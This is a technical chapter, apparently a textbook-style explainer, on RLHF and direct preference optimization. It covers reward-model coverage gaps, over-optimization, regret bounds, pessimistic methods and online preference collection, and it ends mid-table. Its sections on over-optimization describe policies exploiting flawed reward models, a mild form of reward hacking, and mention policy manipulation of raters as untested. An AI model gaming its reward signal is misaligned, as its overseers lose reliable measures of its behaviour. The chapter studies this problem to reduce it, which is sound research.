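# Online exploration and repeated preference collection as remedies for gaps in reward-model coverage

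## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score responses as the raters would, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, its scores can be badly wrong for responses unlike any in that set, and training pushes the language model toward such responses. One remedy is to repeatedly sample responses from the current language model, have raters compare them, and train again, sometimes also steering the language model toward responses that nobody has rated yet.

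A language model assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers call this mapping a policy and write it π(y | x). Pretraining on web text produces a policy that only continues documents. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moved on to executive orders and the calendar of 2009. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference training usually starts from the resulting model, called the reference policy π_ref. In current practice, the later stages of training also include reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference datasets have also grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for its reward model, while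 Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from late 2024, used about a million preference pairs.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A comparison label records the prompt, the response the rater preferred and the one they rejected, but no score for either response and no reason for the choice. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters judge under time pressure and ambiguous instructions, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human raters typically agree with each other only 60 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

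The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such noisy choices into a quantity. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 percent and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Because only the difference in reward matters, adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot measure how good a response is in absolute terms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to a messier process. The single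 reward number represents whatever the raters were responding to in the answers they saw.

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, the estimated reward r̂(x, y). For each comparison, with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)).

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response's estimated reward is 1 higher than the other response's, 0.69 when the two are equal, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower. Minimizing this loss is logistic regression on reward differences. Lambert notes that developers usually make a single pass through the data because further passes cause overfitting.

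This loss does not determine the score of a response unlike any of the labeled ones. The network extrapolates to score such a response, and the quality of the result depends on coverage, which is how much probability the data-collecting policy gives to the responses that matter.

### The objective and its solution

Maximizing the reward alone would let the policy wander anywhere, so the standard objective adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

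J_β(π) = (expected reward of π's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π favors responses that π_ref almost never produces. A small KL weight β allows π to move far from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

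The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solving this formula for r and putting the result into the objective gives

J_β(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so no other policy does better.

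Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 20 percent and B 80 percent, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, and β is 0.5. Then A gets the weight 0.2 · e² ≈ 1.478 and B keeps 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 2.278, gives A 64.9 percent and B 35.1 percent. With β = 5, the best policy would give A just 23 percent. With β = 0.1, it would give A more than 99.9 percent.

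The same formula shows that a reward error with little effect under a strong penalty can dominate the policy under a weak one. Overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds by e^(0.5/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 0.5 and about 148 at β = 0.1.

### Direct preference optimization

For a real language model the sum Z(x) runs over every possible string of text, and nobody can compute it. The original approach is therefore reinforcement learning: sample responses, score them with the reward model, and raise the probability of those that score well. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). They rearranged the solution to express the reward through the policy:

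r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so that term cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π_opt gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's log-ratios as the rewards. In the two-response example, the log-ratio term is 0.5 · log(0.649/0.2) ≈ 0.588 for A and 0.5 · log(0.351/0.8) ≈ −0.412 for B. The difference is 1, which equals the gap between the true rewards, so the predicted chance that A wins is the correct 73 percent. Before training, both terms are zero, so the predicted chance is 50 percent.

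Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, more strongly when the policy still orders the pair wrongly. If only two responses were possible, the preferred one would gain whatever probability the rejected one lost, but this need not happen when there are many possible responses. Lambert describes how DPO often lowers the probability of both labeled responses, the rejected one by more, so the lost probability must go to responses outside the pair. Some researchers suspect that it goes to behavior the data never addressed. The practical effect is not well known.

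### Regret

A policy's regret is its shortfall against the best policy. The simplest version, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, use as their target, is

regret(π̂) = max over π of J_β(π) − J_β(π̂),

where π̂ is the policy that training produced and J_β contains the true reward, not the reward model's estimate. By the identity above, this equals β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_opt).

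In the example, the best policy reaches J = 0.412 and the untrained reference policy reaches 0.2, a regret of 0.212. A policy that always answered A would receive the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.805, for a regret of 0.216, slightly worse than the untrained policy. This ranking depends on β. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small values of β, where the policy may move far from the reference and a bound on this regret also bounds the shortfall in plain reward.

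Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on the comparison data and still produce a policy with large regret. They attribute this mainly to distribution shift, because optimization moves the policy away from the responses on which the error was measured. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret.

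### Over-optimization

In practice, the symptom is over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. As Lambert explains, an over-optimized policy gets better at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but that measure no longer matches the goal.

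Observing this directly would take human labels at every stage of training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, a method many later experiments have copied. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way. For the optimization they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

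The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with a run up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a larger policy as for a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

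Their explanation for the fall is that the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the labeled data. If longer answers are always better among the labeled responses, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, even past the point where they stop being better. Because the rater is simulated, the experiment does not cover the gap between what people choose and what they actually want, nor does it cover deliberate manipulation by the policy, for which the models of 2022 were too weak.

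Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with open models, flipping a quarter of the labels to mimic disagreement among raters, and again found over-optimization. With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimization using the penalty alone, and this significantly reduced the policy's performance.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Beyond a divergence of about log M, further optimization brings no more gain and may do harm. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score closely tracked √log M, which grows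 slowly, increasing by a factor of only 1.4 over this 500-fold range. The theory assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, and they leave collection that adapts to earlier answers as an open problem.

### One data set or repeated rounds

Offline training fixes the comparisons in advance:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the reference policy.
2. Have raters label each pair, and close the data set.
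3. Fit a reward model and optimize the policy against it, or minimize the DPO loss directly.

Online training collects comparisons as the policy changes:

1. Start with the reference policy.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
3. Have raters label them, and add the labels to the data set.
4. Update the policy on the enlarged data set, then return to step 2.

Each pass through steps 2 to 4 of the online procedure is a round, which may contain a single pair or a large batch. The word "online" can be confusing because reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model also samples from the current policy. But it collects no new human judgments, so it is still offline with respect to labels.

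Xie and colleagues describe offline methods as fundamentally limited to behavior that the initial model and the preference data support well. But the value of fresh samples is not always obvious. Lambert points to two recipes from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose preferred responses came from a large Qwen 3 model and whose rejected responses came from a very small one. Neither recipe relied on outputs from the model being trained. Both are based on the idea that the contrast between the responses in a pair matters more than which model produced them.

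Gao and colleagues made an early estimate of how much repeated rounds of preference collection could add under reinforcement learning. They assumed, without testing, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. This gain offsets part of the b term, which they attribute mostly to the policy moving away from the reward model's training data. It does not change the a term, so the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model remains.

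## Coverage, and why a fixed data set leaves gaps in it

A prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Developers sample 100 pairs from this policy and have raters compare them. There is an 82 percent chance that C appears in none of the pairs, in which case the comparisons don't constrain its score. The resulting reward model could then be exact on A and B but give C a reward of 1.

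The mean squared error of this model on the reference policy's responses is only 0.001, because C makes up one response in a thousand. Optimizing against it can still ruin the policy. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives these results:

| Policy | Probability of C | Average reward-model score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.461 | 0.460 |
| Optimized, β = 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.479 | 0.465 |
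| Optimized, β = 0.1 | 16.6% | 0.566 | 0.401 |
| Optimized, β = 0.05 | 97.1% | 0.985 | 0.014 |

The true reward rises slightly and then falls sharply, while the reward model's score keeps rising. At β = 0.05, the policy earns about 0.49 less true reward than one that always answers A. Its regret under J_β, which also includes the KL penalty, is 0.79.

### Why a low average error does not bound regret

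The test error weights the mistake on C by 0.001, the rate at which the reference policy produces C. The loss in true reward depends on how often the new policy produces it. At β = 0.05, the new policy produces C 971 times as often as the reference policy does, because the optimal policy multiplies C's weight by e^(1/0.05), or about 485 million, and A's by only about 22,000.

Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be very low. In the example, if the reward model errs only on C, keeping C below 1 percent of the policy's output at β = 0.05 requires a mean squared error below about 0.00035. If C were ten times rarer, the error would have to be below about 0.00005. The required error therefore depends on how rare the overrated responses are, and a language model has an enormous number of very rare responses.

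The general relation follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For any policy π,

(average error under π) ≤ √(C^π × mean squared error under π_ref),

where C^π is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from π. In the example C^π is 943 for the policy trained at β = 0.05. The bound is √(943 × 0.001) ≈ 0.97, which matches the actual average error because the whole mistake sits on one response.

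A policy can have regret because the reward model underrates the best responses or overrates the ones the policy now produces. The regret is at most the sum of these two errors, the first averaged under the best policy and the second under the trained one. The best policy is fixed, but the trained one depends on where the reward model errs, so without further precautions a guarantee has to allow for every policy that training might produce. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses coverage to turn prediction error into a regret bound. It first subtracts each prompt's average reward, since only differences between responses to the same prompt affect which response is chosen.

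### Five measures of coverage

The density ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) compares how often the policies π and π_ref give response y to prompt x. If π always answers C and π_ref answers C with probability 0.001, the ratio for C is 1,000. Researchers summarize a policy's ratios by their maximum or by their average, C^π. A large value of either means poor coverage.

Best-policy coverage, which the technical literature calls single-policy concentrability, is this number for the best policy alone. If the penalty is ignored, the best policy is to always answer A, and its coverage is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. All-policy coverage is the largest value of this number among all the policies that training can reach. If training can reach every policy on A, B and C, all-policy coverage is 1,000.

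Both measures take the data-collecting policy as given. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked how good the coverage could be if someone chose the data distribution with full knowledge of the problem. Coverability is the smallest all-policy coverage that any distribution achieves:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π and y of π(y | x)/μ(y | x).

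They proved that coverability equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response. In the example, each response can have probability 1, so the sum is 3, and sampling A, B and C equally often achieves it. For a single prompt and the class of all policies, coverability is the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for real text. It becomes useful when policies overlap. If a thousand policies assign 99 percent of their probability identically, and each gives the remaining 1 percent to a response that no other policy produces, their coverability is 0.99 + 1,000 × 0.01, or about 11. The analogous quantity for the best policy alone is useless because it is always 1, which is the coverage obtained by collecting data with that policy.

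Feature-based coverage accounts for generalization from labeled responses to unlabeled ones. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe each response by a list of numbers, its features, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. They define coverage as the smallest constant for which the features' covariance under the target policy is at most that constant times their covariance under the data-collecting policy, in every direction. Suppose a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 5 on A, B and C, determines the reward. Comparing A with B shows that each unit of the feature lowers the reward by 0.1, so C must be worth 0.5 less than A, which rules out the mistaken score of 1 for C. The worst feature-based coverage is 24, for a policy that chooses A and C equally often.

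The measures separate further if C becomes a thousand times rarer and B takes up the difference:

| Measure | π_ref(C) = 0.001 | π_ref(C) = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-policy coverage | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| All-policy coverage | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Feature-based coverage (worst policy) | 24 | 26 |
| Coverability | 3 | 3 |

If C were the best response, best-policy coverage would be as bad as all-policy coverage, but coverability would still be 3. Xie and colleagues note that, for language models, all-policy coverage by the reference policy can grow exponentially in 1/β, while coverability may stay small.

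The modest feature-based numbers depend on the reward following the features. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, tested this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model raised the probability of the unlabeled best response, even as the probability of the preferred labeled responses fell. They then removed the features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, and used 500 responses with labels on half. DPO still shifted probability toward the unlabeled half, but the data gave no information about which of those responses were good.

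### Why offline DPO needs broader coverage

Song and colleagues also compared what DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model each need from the same fixed set of comparisons. They call the reinforcement learning method online, although it uses no new preference labels.

Their analysis uses two conditions on the reference policy. Global coverage requires a constant C_glo such that π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy, prompt and response. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most ε, with a constant C_ε that may depend on ε. For both methods, they assume that the learned reward, which in DPO is implied by the policy's log-ratios, has a mean squared error of at most δ on the reference policy's responses.

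Under global coverage, DPO's regret is at most of order C_glo · √δ. If global coverage fails, some policy satisfies the error condition and still has J_β = −∞. Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The trained policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the estimated objective, so its KL penalty cannot exceed 2R, the largest possible gain in score. Its KL divergence is therefore at most 2R/β, and its regret is at most of order C_ε · √δ with ε = 2R/β.

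The proof of DPO's failure uses three responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. It starts from the best policy and lowers the implied reward of both labeled responses by the same small amount, √δ. This multiplies their probabilities by e^(−√δ/β), and the remaining probability goes to the third response. With β = 0.05 and √δ = 0.01, the third response receives 18 percent. Since the reference policy never produces it, the KL divergence is infinite. DPO's loss does not penalize this because it contains only the labeled responses. Reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on the current policy's own samples, so it would sample the third response and penalize it.

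The infinite loss is an idealization, since a language model normally gives every string some positive probability. Local coverage can also be very poor. The policy trained at β = 0.05 in the A, B and C example has a KL divergence of only 6.6 from the reference policy, but its density ratio on C is 971. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can allow exponentially large ratios. Their result means that reinforcement learning has a weaker requirement than DPO, but a fixed data set may not meet that requirement either.

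They tested the explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on fresh samples from the current policy without new labels. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 percent. Both results are averages over three random seeds. The modified method still had a lower win rate than published results for reinforcement learning, so the missing penalty may explain only part of the difference.

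### Pessimism as the rival remedy

Another response to gaps in the data is to use a pessimistic method, which scores each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data contain no comparison with C, C's reward could be anywhere in that range. The method therefore assigns C a reward of 0 and chooses A.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which one pair of responses has only a single noisy comparison. A policy that maximizes reward under the best-fitting reward model has an expected shortfall above 0.1, while the shortfall of the pessimistic method goes to zero.

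Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak a form of pessimism. The possible error grows with the density ratio, while the KL penalty grows only with its logarithm. For example, the policy that always answers C has a coverage coefficient of 1,000 but a KL divergence of only 6.9. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals C^π up to a constant shift and scale. In DPO, this amounts to replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the density ratio, and clipping extreme values.

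In the example, with the same faulty reward model and β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the combined penalty chooses A 81 percent of the time, B 18 percent and C just under 1 percent. Its true reward is 0.477, compared with 0.460 for the reference policy and 0.014 for the optimal policy under the KL penalty alone.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy π the data cover well. Coming within ε of π's true reward takes on the order of C^π · log|Π|/ε² comparisons, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimal policy for the combined penalty, and bounded implied rewards. In addition, β must be tuned to π. A single β can work for every π at once, but the bound then depends on the square of C^π. Other researchers had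 proposed making DPO pessimistic by adding an ordinary fine-tuning term. Huang and colleagues show that this does not give the same guarantee unless the policy class is convex, which is not true of language models.

The χPO paper's worked example also shows the limit of pessimism. Raters make n comparisons among four kinds of response. The reference policy produces a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. For large n, there is about a 13 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, which then can't show which of the two is better. χPO still comes within about 1/√n of the safe response's reward. DPO with β below 1/(2 log n) can put most of its probability on the wrong rare response and lower the probability of every response in the data. But competing with the good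 rare response is "hopeless" for any method, in the paper's word.

The same limit appears in the A, B and C example if C's true reward is 1 instead of 0. Comparisons between A and B look the same either way. A pessimistic method chooses A in both cases, which is the best choice when C is bad but falls 0.5 short of the best when C is good. Choosing C instead would gain 0.5 in the good case and lose 0.5 in the bad one. No processing can remove this trade-off, because the data don't show whether C is good or bad. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general, that an offline method is limited to the coverage of its data and can guard against the gaps but not fill them.

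Collecting more data from the reference policy would eventually reveal whether C is good or bad, but Kim and colleagues show that the policy's coverage limits how quickly. A rater prefers A to C 62 percent of the time if C is bad and 38 percent of the time if C is good. About 40 comparisons involving C would be enough to distinguish the two cases with 95 percent reliability. The reference policy produces C so rarely that getting those 40 would take roughly 20,000 comparisons in total.

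## What labeling the current model's outputs can and cannot correct

At β = 0.05, a reward model that wrongly gives C a reward of 1 produces a policy that answers C 97.1 percent of the time. If raters then compare the new policy's own responses, most of those responses are C, and a few dozen comparisons of C with A or B expose the error. Once C has its correct score of 0, the optimal policy answers A 91.7 percent of the time, B 8.3 percent, and C about once in 14 million responses. The average true reward rises from 0.014 to 0.492.

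Suppose instead that C's true reward is 1 but the reward model gives it 0. Optimization again produces a policy that answers C once in 14 million responses, but this time C is the best answer. Raters almost never see it, so its score stays at 0. Raters confirm in each new round that A is slightly better than B, and the policy keeps earning about 0.49 less true reward than the best policy.

Nie, Tian and colleagues proved a general version of this asymmetry in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017). They studied data collection that depends on earlier results, as in a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that look promising. Under two natural conditions, mainly that a higher average so far never makes an option less likely to be sampled, the recorded average of every option is too low in expectation. This happens because an option that looks too good gets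 more samples, which pull its average back down, while one that looks too bad gets fewer, so its average stays too low. In their smallest example, an experimenter tries two options once each and then gives a third trial to whichever did better. If both have a true success rate of 50 percent, the expected recorded rate for each is 43.75 percent.

This downward bias applies when the option and the time are fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when results look good, or choosing the option that came out best, biases the average upward, so the net bias can go either way. The response that a reward model currently ranks highest may therefore still be overrated, although further sampling tends to correct this.

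Nie and colleagues also simulated two ways of choosing among three options. When the algorithm always sampled the option with the highest average, its estimate for the best option stayed too low. That error quickly disappeared when the algorithm also favored options with few samples. Xie and colleagues, in their work on exploratory preference optimization, draw the same distinction for language models. Passive exploration means sampling from the current policy without favoring unfamiliar responses. Deliberate exploration changes the training objective or the sampling so that raters also see responses the current policy would rarely produce.

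A simulation in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) shows passive exploration failing in this way. The best of its 1,000 possible responses lies in a region that the reference policy rarely samples. Online DPO never encountered that response in 5,000 rounds of 32 new pairs each (160,000 in all) and settled on a worse one, while three variants with an exploration bonus found the best one. The simulation gives every response its own parameter, so it leaves out the generalization between responses that might help a real reward model.

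### Where the two responses in a pair come from

A comparison provides information about C only if the other response is something else. How often that happens depends on which policy produces each response. These are the rates at β = 0.05, before any new labels change the policy:

| Source of the two responses | Pairs comparing C with A or B, when C is overrated | The same, when C is underrated |
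|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 2 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| Both from the current policy | 56 per 1,000 | 1 per 7 million |
| One from each | 970 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 |

Correcting C's score takes about 40 informative comparisons. If C is overrated, collecting them takes 710 pairs from the current policy, about 20,000 from the reference policy, or 41 if each pair contains one response from each policy. If C is underrated, it takes about 20,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 40,000 mixed pairs, or about 290 million pairs from the current policy.

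The current policy's rate is only 56 per 1,000 in the overrated case because 94 percent of its pairs compare C with C. At a smaller β of 0.02, the faulty policy produces anything other than C about once in 120 million responses. Almost every pair then contains two copies of C, so passive exploration can't correct even an overrated response. Pairing one response from each policy would still give an informative comparison 999 times in 1,000.

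Xie and colleagues similarly warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can explore too little when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their algorithm therefore draws one response from each policy, although in their experiments, at β = 0.1, they drew both from the current policy. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyzes another option, tilting the sampling of one response toward high reward and the other toward low reward. This makes identical pairs less common than under uniform sampling.

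### How one round improves the next

Kim and colleagues explain why passive exploration often works well. Better labels produce a better policy, and that policy's responses are more informative to label. They call this the coverage improvement principle and prove it for online DPO when both responses are drawn from the current policy.

Their theory considers policies of the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)),

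where φ(x, y) is the response's list of features and θ is a list of weights. The reference policy has θ = 0, and the best policy has some unknown weights θ\*, at a distance of at most R from zero. These weights equal the weights of the true reward divided by β, so a small β puts θ\* far from the starting point. In each round, the algorithm samples n pairs from the current policy, has them labeled, and minimizes the DPO loss on that batch alone. It always measures log-ratios against the original reference policy.

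Suppose the current weights are within a distance r of θ\*. Let C(r) be the worst feature-based coverage of the best policy by any policy within that distance. With high probability, the next weights are within a distance r_next of θ\*, where

r_next² ≈ K · C(r)/n.

The constant K depends on β, the number of features, how much they vary, and logarithmic terms. When r is 0, the current policy is the best policy and C(r) is 1. Otherwise, C(r) can be as large as e^(2r), though it may be far smaller. A shorter distance improves coverage, which shortens the distance further.

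As an illustration, let K = 10, R = 3 and C(r) = e^(2r), with 1,000 labels in each round:

| Round | Distance before the round | Coverage C(r) | Distance after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

The coverage penalty almost disappears within four rounds, leaving the ordinary noise of a 1,000-label batch. Under the same formula, one batch of 5,000 labels on the reference policy's outputs reduces the distance only to 0.90. Reaching 0.11 with the reference policy's outputs alone would take more than 300,000 labels.

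The theorem guarantees improvement only if the batch size exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R), the worst coverage at the starting distance. With 400 labels per round, the formula gives a distance of 3.18 after the first round, which is larger than the starting bound of 3, so no improvement is guaranteed however many rounds follow.

Offline training faces the same threshold and also pays for poor coverage every time it tries to reduce the error further. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every possible method that learns from pairs drawn from the reference policy, so a better offline algorithm could not avoid the cost in their worst case. To get within ε of θ\*, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors:

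- Offline learning needs at least C(R)/ε² comparisons.
- On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε) comparisons in total, spread over about log(R/ε) rounds.

With C(R) = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the count is 1,000,000 comparisons offline and about 46,000 on-policy. The difference grows as the required precision increases, because only the offline count multiplies the initial coverage by 1/ε².

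These results assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class contains the best policy. They also assume that the best policy's responses have a variance of at least λ in every feature direction, and the threshold grows as λ shrinks. A milder condition rules out irregular growth of C(r). The comparison of sample counts also assumes that R is roughly 1/β, which amounts to assuming bounded true rewards. If the labels come from a biased judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences.

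#### Batch sizes and a designed sampler

The number of labels needed to make progress changes during training. In the illustration, the distance r shrinks only if a batch has more than K · C(r)/r² labels. This threshold is 448 at a distance of 3, 74 at a distance of 1, and about 1,220 at a distance of 0.1. Batches must be large early on because coverage is poor, and again later because small errors are hard to measure.

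Kim and colleagues prove that when coverage worsens fast enough with distance, a schedule of shrinking batches followed by one large final batch reaches the target error. The number of rounds then grows only with log R and no longer depends on ε. In practice, they recommend using more labels at the start and end of training.

Kim and colleagues also propose a form of deliberate exploration whose guarantee requires neither good initial coverage nor a lower limit on λ. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed before training, that spreads prompts and responses over the features so that no prediction remains very uncertain. Two rounds are enough, with about d · R²/ε² comparisons per round, where d is the number of features. But the method requires computing a suitable distribution over responses for every prompt, and they leave open how to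 avoid this.

#### Experiments with fresh labels

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summarization with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater. In each of five rounds, the current policy wrote two summaries for every prompt, and the reward model marked the better one. Offline DPO instead made five passes over the labels from the first round. Averaged over five runs at β = 0.1, the on-policy version reached clearly higher win rates and reward scores. The offline version stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass.

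The on-policy version received five times as many labels, so some of its advantage in this comparison could come from the number of labels rather than their source. A fairer test would give the offline method the same number of labels on the reference policy's responses.

The general-chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.05 and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The starting model scored 32.0 percent. On-policy DPO reached 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 percent after successive rounds, while three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3 percent. Offline DPO thus achieved about 70 percent of the improvement that on-policy DPO made over three rounds, and on-policy DPO overtook it only in the second round.

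The same experiments covered reward distillation, in which the policy learns from numerical reward differences instead of from which response was preferred. Without the randomness of preference labels, the error can fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. However, it can't fall below the reward model's own error, and because these rounds collect no new human judgments, they don't fill gaps in the human data.

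REBEL, an earlier method of this kind, ties each policy to the one from the previous round instead of to the original reference policy, so the reward accumulates. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, where A should end up with 64.9 percent, two exact rounds would raise it to 93 percent and three to 99 percent. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8 percent in the third round and fell to 42.9 percent by the fifth, a small drop that fits the prediction. A variant that subtracts part of the reward already built into the policy kept improving, reaching 44.1 percent.

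### When the better response never appears

Xie and colleagues use an example with only two responses to prove that passive exploration can fail outright. Response a has reward 1 and response b has reward ½. The reference policy produces a with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), and online DPO samples one pair per round, with both responses from the current policy.

1. The reference policy usually produces b twice. The probability of this is (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε.
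2. Comparing b with itself gives a DPO loss of log 2, about 0.69, for any policy. The data provide no reason to change, so the algorithm may keep the reference policy.
3. The next pair therefore comes from the same policy, and again probably contains only b.
4. For small ε, the chance that a has not appeared after 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37 percent.

Until answer a appears, the policy's regret is at least 1/8. Always answering a would increase reward by nearly 1/2 and incur a KL penalty of β · log(1/ε), which equals 1/8.

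The algorithm can therefore fail for up to ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. The proof uses a policy class that contains only the reference policy and the best policy, and it relies on the algorithm choosing the reference policy when their losses tie. But a different tie-breaking rule would be a guess, since the labels contain no information about a. Xie and colleagues note that the same conclusion holds for offline DPO and for online DPO with large batches.

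The proposition covers only β below about 0.087, and the bound is very sensitive to β:

| β | Reference probability of the better response | Comparisons that may pass without success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 21% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
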